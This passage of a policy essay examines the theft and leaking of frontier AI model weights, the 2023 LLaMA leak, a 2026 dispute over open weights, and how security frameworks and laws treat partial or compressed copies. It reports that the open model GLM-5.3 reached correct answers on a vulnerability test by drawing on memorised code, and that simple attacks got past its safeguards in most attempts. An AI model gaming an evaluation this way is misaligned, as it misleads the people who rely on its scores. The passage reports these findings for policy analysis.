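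Banerjee thinks a fivefold speed-up would make it "dramatically easier" for a country that is behind to overtake the leader. A rival that stole the model seems more likely to catch up than to overtake. The developer would have the same model, its own research methods and usually more chips, so it should gain at least as much from each day of use. The theft would still keep the rival from falling further behind, which may be reason enough to attempt it.

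### The defenders' head start

A leak also gives defenders less time. AISI describes the open-weight lag as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get equal ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

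That period lasted about four months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and anyone could download it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on Chrome browser flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The strategic value of a Mythos leak would have come almost entirely from its timing. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have had similar abilities while most of those 10,000 vulnerabilities were still unknown to the people who could fix them. A leak in September would have added little on this test, as would a damaged copy that leaked in April and took four months to repair.

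GLM-5.3 compares less well with closed models in other tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave it 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. In a separate test, where the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, it used code remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't by itself change the ranking, but it means that scores on public code may not predict how well models would do on private systems.

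### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The LLaMA leak shows how quickly outsiders can build on weights. In February 2023, Meta offered four models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone put the files on BitTorrent. The weights were complete, and Meta had already published the code to run the models and a paper describing them, so people who downloaded the files could reach level 1 almost immediately. They didn't have Meta's training software, and the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

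Within weeks, outsiders supplied much of what was missing. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran compressed versions of the smaller models on ordinary laptops. Researchers at Stanford trained the 7-billion-weight model to follow instructions for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. The leak was not solely responsible, since academic researchers could also get the weights from Meta, but it let hobbyists take part without asking Meta for access.

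Two US senators wrote to Meta that June, warning of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Serious harm that clearly depended on the leaked files is hard to find. When NTIA discusses people who remove safeguards, it cites press coverage of the leak but doesn't describe a particular harm. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a fraudster has no reason to reveal which model wrote an email.

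The LLaMA leak is also a poor guide to the most serious risks. LLaMA was far less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, and the leaked files offered little extra once Meta published the stronger Llama 2 in July. RAND correctly treats the leak as irreversible, but permanent access to a weak model has little strategic value.

### The open-weight dispute of 2026

By 2026, the argument had moved to models that companies deliberately publish. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

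Anthropic didn't sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. In a blog post that CBS News quotes, he said they were at least as likely to make this harder. In September, Fasano and colleagues reported some evidence for Anthropic's position. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They also acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

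Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells chips that run open ones and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic's measurements are still relevant. They show that one open model was easy to misuse, but NVIDIA and Microsoft could accept that finding without supporting a ban.

The dispute is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points to his company's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

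Papadatos's point is strongest where security fixes are slow to reach users. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender with the same model can write a fix faster, but still has to get it onto everyone's computer. Delangue's argument is more convincing for software that its owner can update within hours.

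Most of the companies' arguments don't apply to theft. A hospital can adapt an open model, and a researcher can examine it, because its developer publishes it for everyone with documentation and a licence. When weights are stolen secretly, only the thief gets these benefits. A public leak falls in between because defenders can download the files too. However, they have had no time to prepare, and lawful organizations may not want to use stolen property.

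### Incomplete copies under the rules

Rules about weights mostly assume a complete model. RAND defines the weights it wants to protect as "the learnable parameters of AI models", including the biases, and covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier weights. Read literally, this definition includes even a single layer. A compressed copy contains different numbers, but making one is still a form of copying. RAND's list of threats also includes extracting a model through its interface and training an imitation on its answers.

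RAND then sets out five security levels, according to the attacker that a system can probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels describe attackers without specifying how much of the model is at stake. RAND does assume that theft is easier to detect because frontier models fill terabytes. That assumption is weaker for a small subset of the weights or a heavily compressed copy. RAND also sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model that its developer has already published.

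The US Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025 was the first to control weights directly. It covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Because the threshold applied to training compute, compressing a model wouldn't have taken it outside the rule. An exporter could more plausibly have argued that a single layer didn't count as the model's weights.

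The threshold would also have missed some important models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch labels both figures speculative. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ yet scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so training computation is a rough measure of what a thief would gain.

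California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. It defines a model weight as a single number that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs, so a subset of the weights is clearly covered. A compressed copy is less certain because training did not set its rounded numbers, but it would be odd for a court to exempt a copy that behaves like the original. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights. A theft counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it leads to death or injury, so even the theft of a complete frontier model might not qualify when it happens.

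The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to accounting for what a leak would add to what is already public. Companies that sign it agree to secure the unpublished parameters of their most powerful models, but the duty to protect a model ends once anyone can download a more capable one. The code doesn't set a separate standard for fragments, and the exemption compares whole models. A regulator could extend the comparison to what someone could rebuild from a fragment, but would need to estimate how well the rebuilt model would work.
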